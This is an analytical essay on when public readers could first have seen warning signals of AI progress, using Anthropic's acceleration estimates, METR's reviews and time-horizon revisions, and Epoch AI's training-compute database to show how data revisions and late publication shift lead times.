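Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. It wrote in its public August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of METR's work, reports that the private version was less definite. The company's central estimate was just under two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private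 figures.

If the rule is "warn when the central estimate reaches 2", nobody had a warning in August. If it is "warn when Anthropic thinks a factor of 2 plausible", Anthropic had one in August, METR got one when it read the private version, and the public got one only when METR described it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public learned of this judgement 113 days after 15 July.

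Even a threshold set in advance left room for argument, because Anthropic and METR could each claim the right to date the crossing. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought it looked as if Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis in the coming weeks, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An analyst who hasn't named the source in advance can wait for both assessments and use the more convenient date.

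METR's main measurement was the growth of Anthropic's scores on a composite of many benchmarks. Since October 2025 these had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Even the lower end of that interval meets a rule of "warn at 1.5", but the estimate falls short of a rule of "warn at 2". METR's overall judgement, which also drew on evidence it couldn't publish, was "around twice". Whoever writes the note would therefore have to specify which of METR's outputs counts.

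The estimate also depends on which models the reader knows about. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of those models had finished training between July and October. If the rule was "warn at 1.8", a public reader in early November using the latest published figure would have had no warning, while a reader inside Anthropic could have had one as soon as the company scored the newest models.

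METR's check of the past values on which all this rests was more an audit of Anthropic's records than a new measurement. Anthropic gave METR the internal scores, with sample tasks and graded answers, and records of computing power, staff numbers and spending, so METR could recalculate the trend and look at how Anthropic had graded individual tasks. But Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor got access to the unreleased models themselves, so it did not repeat the tests. Anthropic also refused a small number of METR's requests for data.

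Such an audit can't resolve one uncertainty about the older values. METR warned that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), which would make the later growth look faster than it was. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was only 1.4 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Understated early scores would explain the gap, but so would other developers tuning their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

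The public can check much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Because of the redactions, anyone outside trying to measure lead time has the date of METR's conclusion but very few of the dated values behind it.

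Readers closer to the data can also be wrong. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months before with an earlier model. A rule of "warn when staff say they work twice as fast" would have been met long before METR found anything like a doubling in the benchmark scores. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company's survey was small and poorly framed.

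### Values published long after their date

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a new indicator, the R&D Automation Index, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning that it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research at that level was under 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

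The public got the February value 201 days after the end of February, and the August value 17 days after the end of August. If Anthropic had always published after 17 days, the February value would have come out on 17 March. The other 184 days of delay are due to the indicator being invented late. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) shows that the chart goes back to August 2025, so some values were even older when they were published.

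Choosing the threshold afterwards is especially tempting for this indicator. Any threshold from 1 to 26 percent was first met between February and August, so the choice can move the hindsight lead by up to six months. The public's real-time lead is the same for all of these thresholds because its readable date is always 17 September.

It is less clear when Anthropic itself could have read the index. The company built it by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records. It had February's messages in February, but it may not have had ratings for them until much later. A different model might also rate the same messages differently, so the February figure could change without any new information about February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method yet and that letting AI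 assess AI-generated work is risky.

Anthropic plans to keep publishing the index and to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk teams have. With regular publication, future values would no longer come from an index invented after the period they measure. The evaluators would often know a value before the public did, so an analyst would need to record separately the date when evaluators could first read it.

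Survey results can arrive just as late even when the survey isn't new. AI Impacts, a research group that asks AI researchers when they expect machines to reach various abilities, surveyed them in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, about 21 months later. It had run similar surveys before, so the whole gap is publication delay.

Suppose the rule was "warn when the median respondent expects a certain ability within ten years", the survey met it, and AI systems acquired the ability in March 2026. If the warning is dated to December 2024, its lead time is 15 months, but the public received it six months after the event. AI Impacts could have had the warning as soon as it had counted the answers. The researchers who responded could not, because each knew only their own answer and the rule requires the median.

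## Rebuilding a data series as it stood on a past date

Publishers of AI indicators usually show only the current version of their data. An analyst who wants an older version often has to rebuild it from papers, archived pages and other people's notes. A good example is Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models, which includes estimates of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

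Suppose an analyst writes this note. The indicator is the highest training compute that Epoch estimates for any released model. The warning occurs once the indicator reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that the EU's AI Act also uses. The event is the first announcement by a developer other than OpenAI that it has trained a model with at least that much compute. The reader is the public. The event occurred on 22 November 2023, when the start-up Inflection announced Inflection-2 and reported its training compute as 10²⁵ FLOP.

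The earliest model in Epoch AI's table of models above 10²⁵ FLOP is GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10²⁵. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so the hindsight lead is 253 days. To calculate the real-time lead, the analyst has to find out when the FLOP figure first became public.

### The procedure

1. List every value in today's series with its reference date, and add any that appear only in older copies.
2. Find the first public appearance of each value.
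3. Record each later change to the value, its definition or its stated uncertainty.
4. Write one row for each version of each value, with the reference date, the value, the first date on which the public had it, the last date on which it was current, and the proof.
5. Choose a date and keep the rows that were valid on it. These rows are the vintage.

Repeating the last step for successive dates, and applying the signal rule each time, gives the readable date.

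Column names can mislead. In Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, "Publication date" means the date the model came out, which is the reference date, not the date Epoch published its estimate. If Epoch knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. A model listed under 1 July 2019 may therefore have come out at any time that year.

The rows follow ALFRED's design. When a revised figure comes out, ALFRED closes the old row and adds a new one, which has no end date until the next revision (Stierholz 2005, *Economic Data as Snapshots in Time*). According to slides from FRED, the database also stores the day staff entered each value, so that they can trace typing errors. Storing the entry date is worth copying because it separates the analyst's own corrections from the publisher's revisions.

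### The rows for GPT-4

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the figure rests on second-hand reports, from which Epoch roughly estimated the hardware and the length of the training run. The calculation has this form:

$$\text{compute} = \text{chip-hours} \times 3600 \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the training run achieves. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) takes its figure of 57 million Nvidia A100 chip-hours from Epoch's database. At top speed, an A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second, so the chips could have done 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. A utilisation of 33 percent gives Epoch's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵. Epoch considers 30 to 50 percent typical, which would give 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁵.

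GPT-3's training compute is much easier to date. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced the model, reported it as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. The developers calculated this by multiplying 174.6 billion parameters by 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) and by six operations per parameter per token.

Epoch's live database doesn't show when its estimate of GPT-4's training compute first appeared, because Epoch overwrites cells when it corrects them and stores only the time of each row's latest change. The best evidence is other people's copies of the number. *GPT-4* (Matuschak, 2023), a page of personal notes last updated on 13 July 2023, lists 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Metaculus forecasting question *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022) resolved at the same number on 23 October 2023.

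| Model | Reference date | Value (FLOP) | First known | Last valid | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ | May 2020 | open | Developers' paper |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | none | 14 March 2023 | between 14 March and 13 July 2023 | None for the exact day |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | between 14 March and 13 July 2023 | open | Matuschak's notes, then the Metaculus question |

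The GPT-4 estimate is the same in the notes, on Metaculus and in Epoch's table, so these sources give no reason to add a row for a revised value. But its stated uncertainty did change. Epoch used to label an estimate "speculative" if it relied on several assumptions that could be wrong. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that on 19 June 2024 Epoch redefined its labels as 90% confidence intervals, and "speculative" now means a factor of 31 in either direction. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, so its interval runs from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶.

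GPT-4 doesn't trigger a warning under a rule that requires the lower end of the interval to reach 10²⁵. Before June 2024 the label didn't give a lower end, so an analyst using such a rule needs another row for GPT-4 that starts on 19 June 2024.

### Carrying an interval into the lead time

A copy of a value proves only that the value was public by the date of the copy. The publication date *P* therefore lies between *a*, the last date on which the value was certainly not public, and *b*, the first date on which it certainly was. If the event happened on date *E*, the real-time lead *L* has limits too:

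$$a \le P \le b \;\Rightarrow\; E-b \;\le\; L \;\le\; E-a$$

For GPT-4, *a* is the release date and *b* is 13 July 2023, so the public's lead was between 132 and 253 days. The hindsight lead could be right or up to 121 days too long. If the event also has a range of possible dates, the shortest lead ends on the earliest date and the longest lead ends on the latest.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) is weak evidence for narrowing the interval. The paper, from June 2023, lists the training compute of every model it evaluated except GPT-4, "for which numbers are not available". Moving *a* to 1 June on that basis would cut the longest possible lead to 174 days. But the paper shows only that one group of researchers had no figure, and they may have missed an entry in somebody's database. The quoted phrase may also come from a later version of the paper. A capture of Epoch's database from, say, 1 May 2023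 with an empty cell for GPT-4 would be much better evidence, since the rule refers to Epoch's estimate.

The result should give the full interval rather than its midpoint. The midpoint of 192 days could be mistaken for a measurement, though no evidence favours it over 140 or 250. If an interval runs from −20 to 60 days, the analyst can't tell whether the warning came before the event, and an average that includes the midpoint of 20 would hide this.

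Intervals also affect which rows are selected. GPT-4's estimate was certainly public on 1 August 2023, but it is unclear whether it was public on 1 May. For 1 May the analyst therefore needs two vintages, one in which every value with an uncertain release date came out as early as possible and one in which it came out as late as possible. Here the rule gives a warning only in the early vintage.

When several models could have triggered the rule, an estimate with a precise publication date can reduce the uncertainty left by one with an imprecise date. Suppose the estimate for model X came out between 1 and 30 June and the estimate for model Y between 10 and 15 June, and both are above the threshold. The readable date can't be later than 15 June, even if the estimate for X came out after that.

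### Which proof to trust

The best proof comes from a third party that recorded both the value and the date and had no reason to alter either. The table ranks the common kinds of proof on that basis, from strongest to weakest.

| Proof | Who sets the date | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Paper with a version history | The preprint server | The number is missing from the version of that date, or comes from older data |
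| Archived web page | The archive | The capture lacks the chart's data, or the data are older than the capture |
| Commit in a code repository | Usually the person who makes the change | That person can set any date, or the repository was private |
| Publisher's changelog | The publisher | It omits changes |
| Post or news report | The author or outlet | Somebody edited it later, rounded the number or copied it from elsewhere |

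Preprint servers such as arXiv keep each version of a paper with its date. The analyst has to open the version that was current on the date in question, because the link usually leads to the newest. The analyst also has to separately date any numbers the paper quotes from other work. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives GPT-4's training compute as 10²⁵ FLOP in a footnote that cites a 2023 estimate by Steinhardt. Until somebody checks what Steinhardt published, the footnote shows only that the rounded figure was public by March 2025. The analyst also can't use it to date Epoch's estimate, which is twice as high.

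Archived pages can contain data much older than the capture. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) republishes Epoch's estimates. An archived copy from 5 September 2025 lists that day as the date the site retrieved the data, but lists 12 March as the date the data were last updated. An analyst who relied on the retrieval date would place the vintage almost six months too late. With interactive charts, an archive may also save the page without the file that contains the chart's data.

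A commit is a saved change to the files in a repository. In Git, the most widely used version control system, a commit's identifier depends on its contents, so nobody can alter an old file and keep the same identifier. The commit's date is weaker evidence, because the person making the commit can set it by hand. If the hosting site logged when the files arrived, that date is better evidence. Archived metadata from Our World in Data includes a checksum, a short code calculated from a file, alongside the dataset version "2024-02-15". An analyst can use a checksum to test whether two copies are identical, but not to establish when either copy first became public.

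A changelog that gives the date, old value and new value of each change would answer most questions about what a series contained on a past date. Epoch's changelog has three entries, from June 2024 to July 2025, about documentation, column order and formulas. One entry mentions a new formula for training hardware's power draw, which presumably changed many values in that column, but it doesn't list them. METR's log of changes to its time horizons also has flaws.

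Posts and news reports are the least reliable sources, but they can preserve numbers that are no longer available elsewhere. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forum post from before GPT-4's release, quotes 3.14 × 10²³ for GPT-3 from Epoch's dataset, which shows that the dataset contained this value by then.

A post that contradicts today's data is often more useful for rebuilding a past version of a series than one that agrees with them. FRED's slides describe a newsletter article reporting that the US personal saving rate had turned negative in the third quarter of 2005. The revised data show a positive rate, so the article now looks mistaken, but the rate was negative in the vintage from just before the article came out.

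The end date of GPT-4's interval comes from the lowest-ranked kind of evidence, the "last updated" line on Matuschak's page, which he could have left unchanged when editing the page. An analyst who doesn't trust that date has to use the Metaculus question instead, which makes the lead 30 to 253 days. Both sources probably copied Epoch's number, so their agreement doesn't make the estimate more accurate, but they are separate evidence that the number was public.

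### Recognising backcasts

The clearest sign of a backcast is a reference date before anyone published the indicator. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), an early publication of the data that became Epoch's database, covers systems going back to 1952. Nobody published this series until decades later, so its early values are backcasts.

Some numbers were public before a tracker existed. Epoch's entry for GPT-3 dates from 2022 at the earliest, but the figure had been in OpenAI's paper since May 2020. If the rule allows estimates from any source, the first known date is May 2020, but if it allows only Epoch's, the value is a backcast. In that case, the analyst should label the row "backcast" and use the later calculation's publication date as the first known date, which automatically keeps the row out of all earlier vintages.

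A calculation's inputs can also show that a value was added late, even to a series that already existed. Anthropic has released few details about Claude 3 Opus, so Epoch estimated its compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fitted a curve of score against compute, using only models with known compute that were at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3. It then found the compute that matched Claude 3 Opus's score on each curve and took the median, 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody could have made this estimate when Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024, because Llama 3 did not come out until April.

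Such values can also change without any new information about the model. Adding models to the calibration set shifts the curves and every estimate read from them. When Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would be enough to put Claude 3 Opus below the 10²⁵ threshold.

### Old methods and old data

If an indicator is calculated from data, rebuilding it as it stood on a past date takes the calculation method used then as well as the data. Stierholz points out that economists often can't replicate one another's work because they lack the program as well as the dataset. For an AI benchmark, the tasks and scoring rules must also be the ones in use on that date.

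*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* shows how much the choice of method can matter on a single vintage. It measured the growth of training compute among models that set a new compute record. For 2016 to 2022, the doubling time was 8.5 months, based on seven models. Leaving out two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, gave 7.5 months, based on nine models. The sample grew because the Go programs had used so much compute that several later models failed to beat their record. Under a rule of "warn when the doubling time falls below eight months", only the second estimate would have triggered a warning in February 2022.

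A real-time replay runs the old method on the old data. A pseudo-real-time replay runs today's method on today's data, cut off at the past date. The two mixed cases run the old method on today's data, with the same cutoff, or today's method on the old data.

| Method | Data | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Of the date | Of the date | Did this reader get a warning, and when? |
| Today's | Of the date | Would today's indicator have worked on the figures people had? |
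| Of the date | Today's, cut off at the date | How would the old indicator have done with corrected figures? |
| Today's | Today's, cut off at the date | Would today's indicator have worked if today's figures had been available at once? |

McGuckin and colleagues applied a later method to old data, using the 1996 list of components with data vintages from 1989 onwards. Pseudo-real-time replays are more common because they don't require an archive of old vintages. Like the out-of-sample tests of the leading index, they use values that were not available at the time.

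GPT-4 illustrates this. Someone who cuts today's data at 1 April 2023 still has its 2.1 × 10²⁵. That is 67 times GPT-3's compute, 34 months later, which gives a doubling time of

$$34 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 67} \approx 5.6 \text{ months}$$

A rule that triggers a warning when the doubling time from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is below six months gives one on 1 April in pseudo-real time. In a real-time replay, the warning is certain only from 13 July, when the estimate can be shown to have been public.

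Cutting off today's data at a past date also leaves too many models in the data. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, fitted their forecasts to data from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024, because Epoch's database lags behind releases by "a handful of months". A real vintage is therefore missing models from its latest months that Epoch has since added to today's data.

The database can also change further back. One of Epoch's criteria for a notable model is more than 1,000 citations. If a model from 2018 passed that number in 2021, it appears in today's list of notable models for 2018, although a reader in 2018 could not have known it would qualify.

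Pseudo-real-time replays are still useful for deciding whether to rely on an indicator in future, particularly if its values now come out quickly and are rarely revised. Their lead times shouldn't go into a table of warnings that people actually received.

### When no old version survives

Sometimes the old data are gone. When the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis built ALFRED, its staff found that almost every library had thrown out the oldest press releases and that the issuing agencies no longer had copies either. Agencies had also overwritten their electronic files because disk space was scarce, a loss Stierholz calls permanent.

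An analyst should ask the publisher for saved copies before giving up. Epoch's guide describes a script that saves the main table to Epoch's Google Drive on the first day of every month. If the script was already running in spring 2023, those copies would narrow the window for dating GPT-4's estimate from four months to one.

If the publisher can't help, indirect evidence may still narrow down the date. Kumar and Manning, writing on 24 April 2025, cite Epoch for two public models above 10²⁶. Epoch's table, whose newest models date from May 2025, also has only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but Claude Opus 4 didn't come out until 22 May. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is in the table at 6.4 × 10²⁵. Unless Kumar and Manning counted differently, some model had a higher estimate in April than it has in the table.

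The most likely candidate is GPT-4.5, whose compute estimate Epoch AI has probably changed at least once without mentioning it in its changelog. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (26 September 2025) estimates in a footnote that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train and that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less. Yet Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly eight times the table's figure for GPT-4.5. Cost is an imperfect guide to compute because chips differ in price and speed, but those differences are unlikely to explain a factor of eight.

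The signal rule determines how the analyst can use this evidence. For "warn when a second model exceeds 10²⁶", the count is enough, because the analyst doesn't need to know which model it was. Epoch's table dates the crossing to 22 May 2025, but if Kumar and Manning's count is right, the public had the warning by 24 April at the latest. For "warn when the estimate for GPT-4.5 exceeds 10²⁶", there is no dated value to use, so the analyst should drop the case and report the omission. Using today's figure would mix a lead time calculated in hindsight into the real-time results.

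Dropping cases for lack of records can bias the results, because more records survive for famous models. People copied GPT-4's number into their notes within four months, which few would do for an obscure model. The analyst should report how many cases are missing and how much they could change the results. If only seven of ten warnings have dates, the analyst can give a range for the share that came before the event, with the low end assuming that none of the other three did and the high end assuming that all three did.

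## Worked example: when METR's time horizon first showed two hours

METR changed its time horizon twice within a year of introducing it, so the public record contains several vintages for the same models. They make it possible to work out when the metric first showed two hours and to compare that date with later versions of the data. This is the note for the exercise:

- The indicator is the 50% time horizon that METR currently publishes for each model.
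- The main rule is "warn when the highest estimate is at least 120 minutes".
- A stricter rule is "warn when the lower end of any model's 95% confidence interval is above 120 minutes".
- The reader is the public.
- The event is the UK AI Security Institute's first report of a model completing its 32-step range, in April 2026. The institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models, and a range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks.

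### How METR fits a horizon

The logistic curve that METR fits for each model has two unknowns, the horizon *h* and the steepness *β*. A model with an *h* of 120 minutes and a *β* of 1 should succeed at 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Real success rates vary more among tasks of similar length. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

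To find *h* and *β*, METR looks for the pair that makes the model's actual results most probable, which means maximising this sum over all tasks:

$$\sum_t w_t\,\big[S_t \log p_t + (1-S_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

Here *p* is the chance of success that the curve gives for a task, and *S* is the share of the model's attempts at it that succeeded. A family is a group of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, and each task's weight *w* is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

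METR computes the confidence interval by drawing task families at random from the suite, then tasks from those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refitting the curve. It repeats this many times to see how much *h* varies. The interval therefore mostly reflects which tasks happen to be in the suite. This matters a lot near two hours, because METR's original data had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

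### What each version changed

The first version, TH1, dates from March 2025, when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported horizons for 13 models on 170 tasks. All 13 models came out before the metric did, so their values are backcasts, as are the values for any models from before March 2025 that METR added later. The value for GPT-2, from 2019, is partly an assumption. GPT-2 didn't work with METR's testing software, so the researchers entered a score of zero for every task in the two harder sets, arguing that this was reasonable because the much more capable GPT-3 had scored zero on them.

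On 29 January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed 53 other tasks, many of which had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or were easy to cheat on. It switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. It re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models in TH1, partly because some were no longer available.

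Under the note above, TH1.1 is a revision of an existing indicator. If TH1.1 were itself the indicator, every value for a 2025 model would be a backcast, and no warning could come before 29 January 2026. Both definitions are reasonable, but an analyst who switches between them after seeing the results can move the readable date by months.

The third change was a correction. As METR explains in an account of its modelling assumptions, the fitting program had subtracted a penalty for steep curves:

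$$C\sum_t w_t\,\big[S_t \log p_t + (1-S_t)\log(1-p_t)\big] - \beta^2$$

Statisticians call this regularisation. *C* sets the weight of the data relative to the penalty, and METR had set it to 10, low enough to make the curves too flat. Suppose a strong model succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks, and the suite has few tasks long enough to show where its success rate falls to half. With *β* at 1, the curve reaches 50 percent at 240 minutes. If the penalty lowers *β* to 0.9, the curve flattens and reaches 50 percent at 280 minutes. For a weak model that succeeds at 20 percent of one-hour tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 15 minutes to 13. On 3 March 2026 METR raised *C* to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

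The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent. The largest visible change is for Claude Opus 4.6, from the 14 hours 30 minutes given in Wikipedia's *METR* article on 21 February to 11 hours 59 minutes. A rule to warn at 14 hours would have triggered a warning on 20 February, when METR listed the model, and withdrawn it 11 days later.

The table below compares the vintages in minutes, with the lower end of the 95% interval in brackets. The first column has values recorded in 2025. Kwa and colleagues reported the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdko noted the other three in *tdko's Shortform* when METR announced GPT-5's result. The next two columns come from METR's TH1.1 announcement, which printed old and new values together. The last column comes from *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* by Donahue (2026), who retrieved METR's figures through Epoch AI on 21 March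 2026.

| Model | Released | Noted in 2025 | TH1, final | TH1.1, 29 January 2026 | TH1.1, 21 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 59 | 56 (28) | 60 (32) | 60.4 (33) |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 92 | 94 (48) | 121 (74) | 119.7 (73) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – | 86 (44) | 101 (58) | 100.4 (60) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 110 | 109 (48) | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | – | 114 (56) | – | 100.5 (60) |
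| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 137 | 138 (68) | 214 (117) | 203.0 (114) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | – | – | – | 224.3 (137) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | – | 173 (81) | – | 223.7 (135) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – | 289 (110) | 320 (170) | 293.0 (161) |

Donahue's copy is second-hand, but there are two reasons to trust it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says Epoch takes its values directly from METR's analysis, and the copy lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 718.8 minutes, which matches METR's corrected figure of 11 hours 59 minutes.

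### Two hours by the best estimate

In the data of 29 January 2026, o3 is the earliest model at 120 minutes or more. Those data therefore place the crossing on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released it. No reader could have seen a two-hour horizon that day, because TH1 had o3 at about an hour and a half. (The 94 comes from a table that METR published nine months later. For the value on the day itself, the document to file is METR's report on o3, which came out with the model.)

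Grok 4 then reached 110 minutes in July, still short of two hours. The first published value above 120 minutes was GPT-5's, announced as 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. If GPT-5's release on 7 August is taken as the date when published results first showed the crossing, the January data place it 113 days too early. The whole gap is due to revision, since METR published its first result for o3 on the day the model was released.

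METR was not very concerned about these changes, because most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals. This was true of o3, whose old interval ran from 48 to 165 minutes. But an estimate can stay within its old interval and still cross a threshold that lies there, such as two hours.

On a smooth trend that doubles every seven months, raising every horizon by 29 percent, as happened to o3's, would move a crossing by about two and a half months:

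$$7 \times \log_2\frac{121}{94} \approx 2.6 \text{ months}$$

The crossing date moved further than that because it can only fall on a model's release date, and the best models come out months apart.

The regularisation fix then lowered o3's time horizon from 121 to 119.7 minutes. On the March data, o3 therefore falls about 20 seconds short of the threshold, GPT-5 becomes the first model to cross it, on 7 August, and the difference between the hindsight and real-time dates drops from 113 days to zero. An analyst who rounded to whole minutes would get 120 and keep the April date, so the note should have said whether to round.

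Neither date is settled. The January announcement lists o3's horizon on the new tasks as 121 minutes in the main table, and as 119 and 116 minutes in a comparison of the new testing software with the old. The March interval for o3 was 73 to 192 minutes, so the data don't establish whether its horizon was above or below two hours. The evidence that GPT-5's horizon exceeded two hours is much stronger. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35 percent, and even a reduction of that size would leave GPT-5 at 132 minutes.

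The difference of zero also depends on using two hours as the threshold. The table shows the same calculation for two other thresholds, with the March data as the hindsight data.

| Threshold | First crossing in the March data | First published value that met the rule | Difference in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | o3, 16 April 2025 | Grok 4, 20 July 2025 | 95 |
| 120 minutes | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 0 |
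| 180 minutes | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 19 December 2025 | 134 |

With a 180-minute threshold, the error comes from the revision of GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to over 200. A reader in autumn 2025 would not have seen a three-hour horizon until Claude Opus 4.5, although the current chart shows GPT-5 passing three hours in August. So the fix removed the error for the two-hour rule only because o3 happened to be close to that threshold.

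The date of the two-hour crossing could change again because METR didn't include Grok 4 in the January re-estimate. Grok 4's last known horizon was 109 minutes, so it would need to rise by only about 10 percent to reach two hours. On the new tasks, o3's horizon rose by 29 percent, Claude Opus 4's by 18 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 7 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's horizon fell from 114 minutes to about 100 by March. If METR had tested Grok 4 again, the crossing might well be in July.

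### Two hours by the lower bound

No model in TH1 had an interval entirely above two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest, with a lower bound of 110 minutes. In TH1.1 its lower bound is 170 minutes, so the stricter rule gives a warning on 29 January 2026. No other model in the January table met the rule, though GPT-5 narrowly missed it with a lower bound of 117 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 hadn't changed, and METR's estimate of its time horizon had risen by only 11 percent, from 289 to 320 minutes, while the lower bound had risen by 55 percent. The lower bound rose mostly because the interval narrowed, which METR attributes to the additional tasks. The public got this warning when METR finished improving its test, two months after Anthropic released the model.

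The January data place the crossing at the release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 66 days before those data were public. METR took 25 days to list the model, and the revision came 41 days later.

On 3 February 2026, METR listed Gemini 3 Pro and the TH1.1 value for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, two slightly earlier models it had skipped. In the March data, their lower bounds are 137 and 135 minutes. (Donahue labels the second "GPT-5.1", but the release date fits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.) The hindsight crossing therefore moves back again, to Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, this time because METR added models rather than because it revised the earlier crossing. The readable date stays at 29 January, so the difference grows to 72 days.

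GPT-5 still fails the stricter rule in March, with a lower bound of 114 minutes. But lower bounds are partly random. METR's announcement gives two intervals for the same 289-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, one starting at 110 minutes and the other at 104, presumably because METR drew the random samples twice. Another draw might also move GPT-5's bound by a few minutes. If GPT-5 had passed in January, the readable date would have been the same, but the hindsight crossing would have moved to August 2025 and the error would have grown from 66 days to 175.

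### Leads against one event

AISI's report could serve as the event. Its date could be anywhere from 1 to 30 April 2026, so each lead time is a range. This uncertainty is the same for every row, so it doesn't affect the differences between rows.

| Rule | Data | Date of the warning | Lead in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of at least 120 minutes | Hindsight, January 2026 | 16 April 2025 | 350 to 379 |
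| | Hindsight, March 2026 | 7 August 2025 | 237 to 266 |
| | Real time | 7 August 2025 | 237 to 266 |
| Lower bound above 120 minutes | Hindsight, January 2026 | 24 November 2025 | 128 to 157 |
| | Hindsight, March 2026 | 18 November 2025 | 134 to 163 |
| | Real time | 29 January 2026 | 62 to 91 |

The longest figure gives about a year's notice, but a cautious reader who wanted the whole interval above two hours had two to three months.

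These leads show how the arithmetic works but don't validate the indicator. Nothing in METR's method implies that a two-hour horizon on mostly software tasks should come before a completed attack on AISI's range, and the threshold was chosen here after the event was known. Any other event in April 2026, even one unrelated to AI, would have the same leads.

METR had more notice than the public for GPT-5. Its *June-August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes METR's evaluation of the model before deployment, so staff could have seen the two-hour warning before 7 August. They must also have seen the TH1.1 values before the announcement on 29 January.

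### How reliable the dates are

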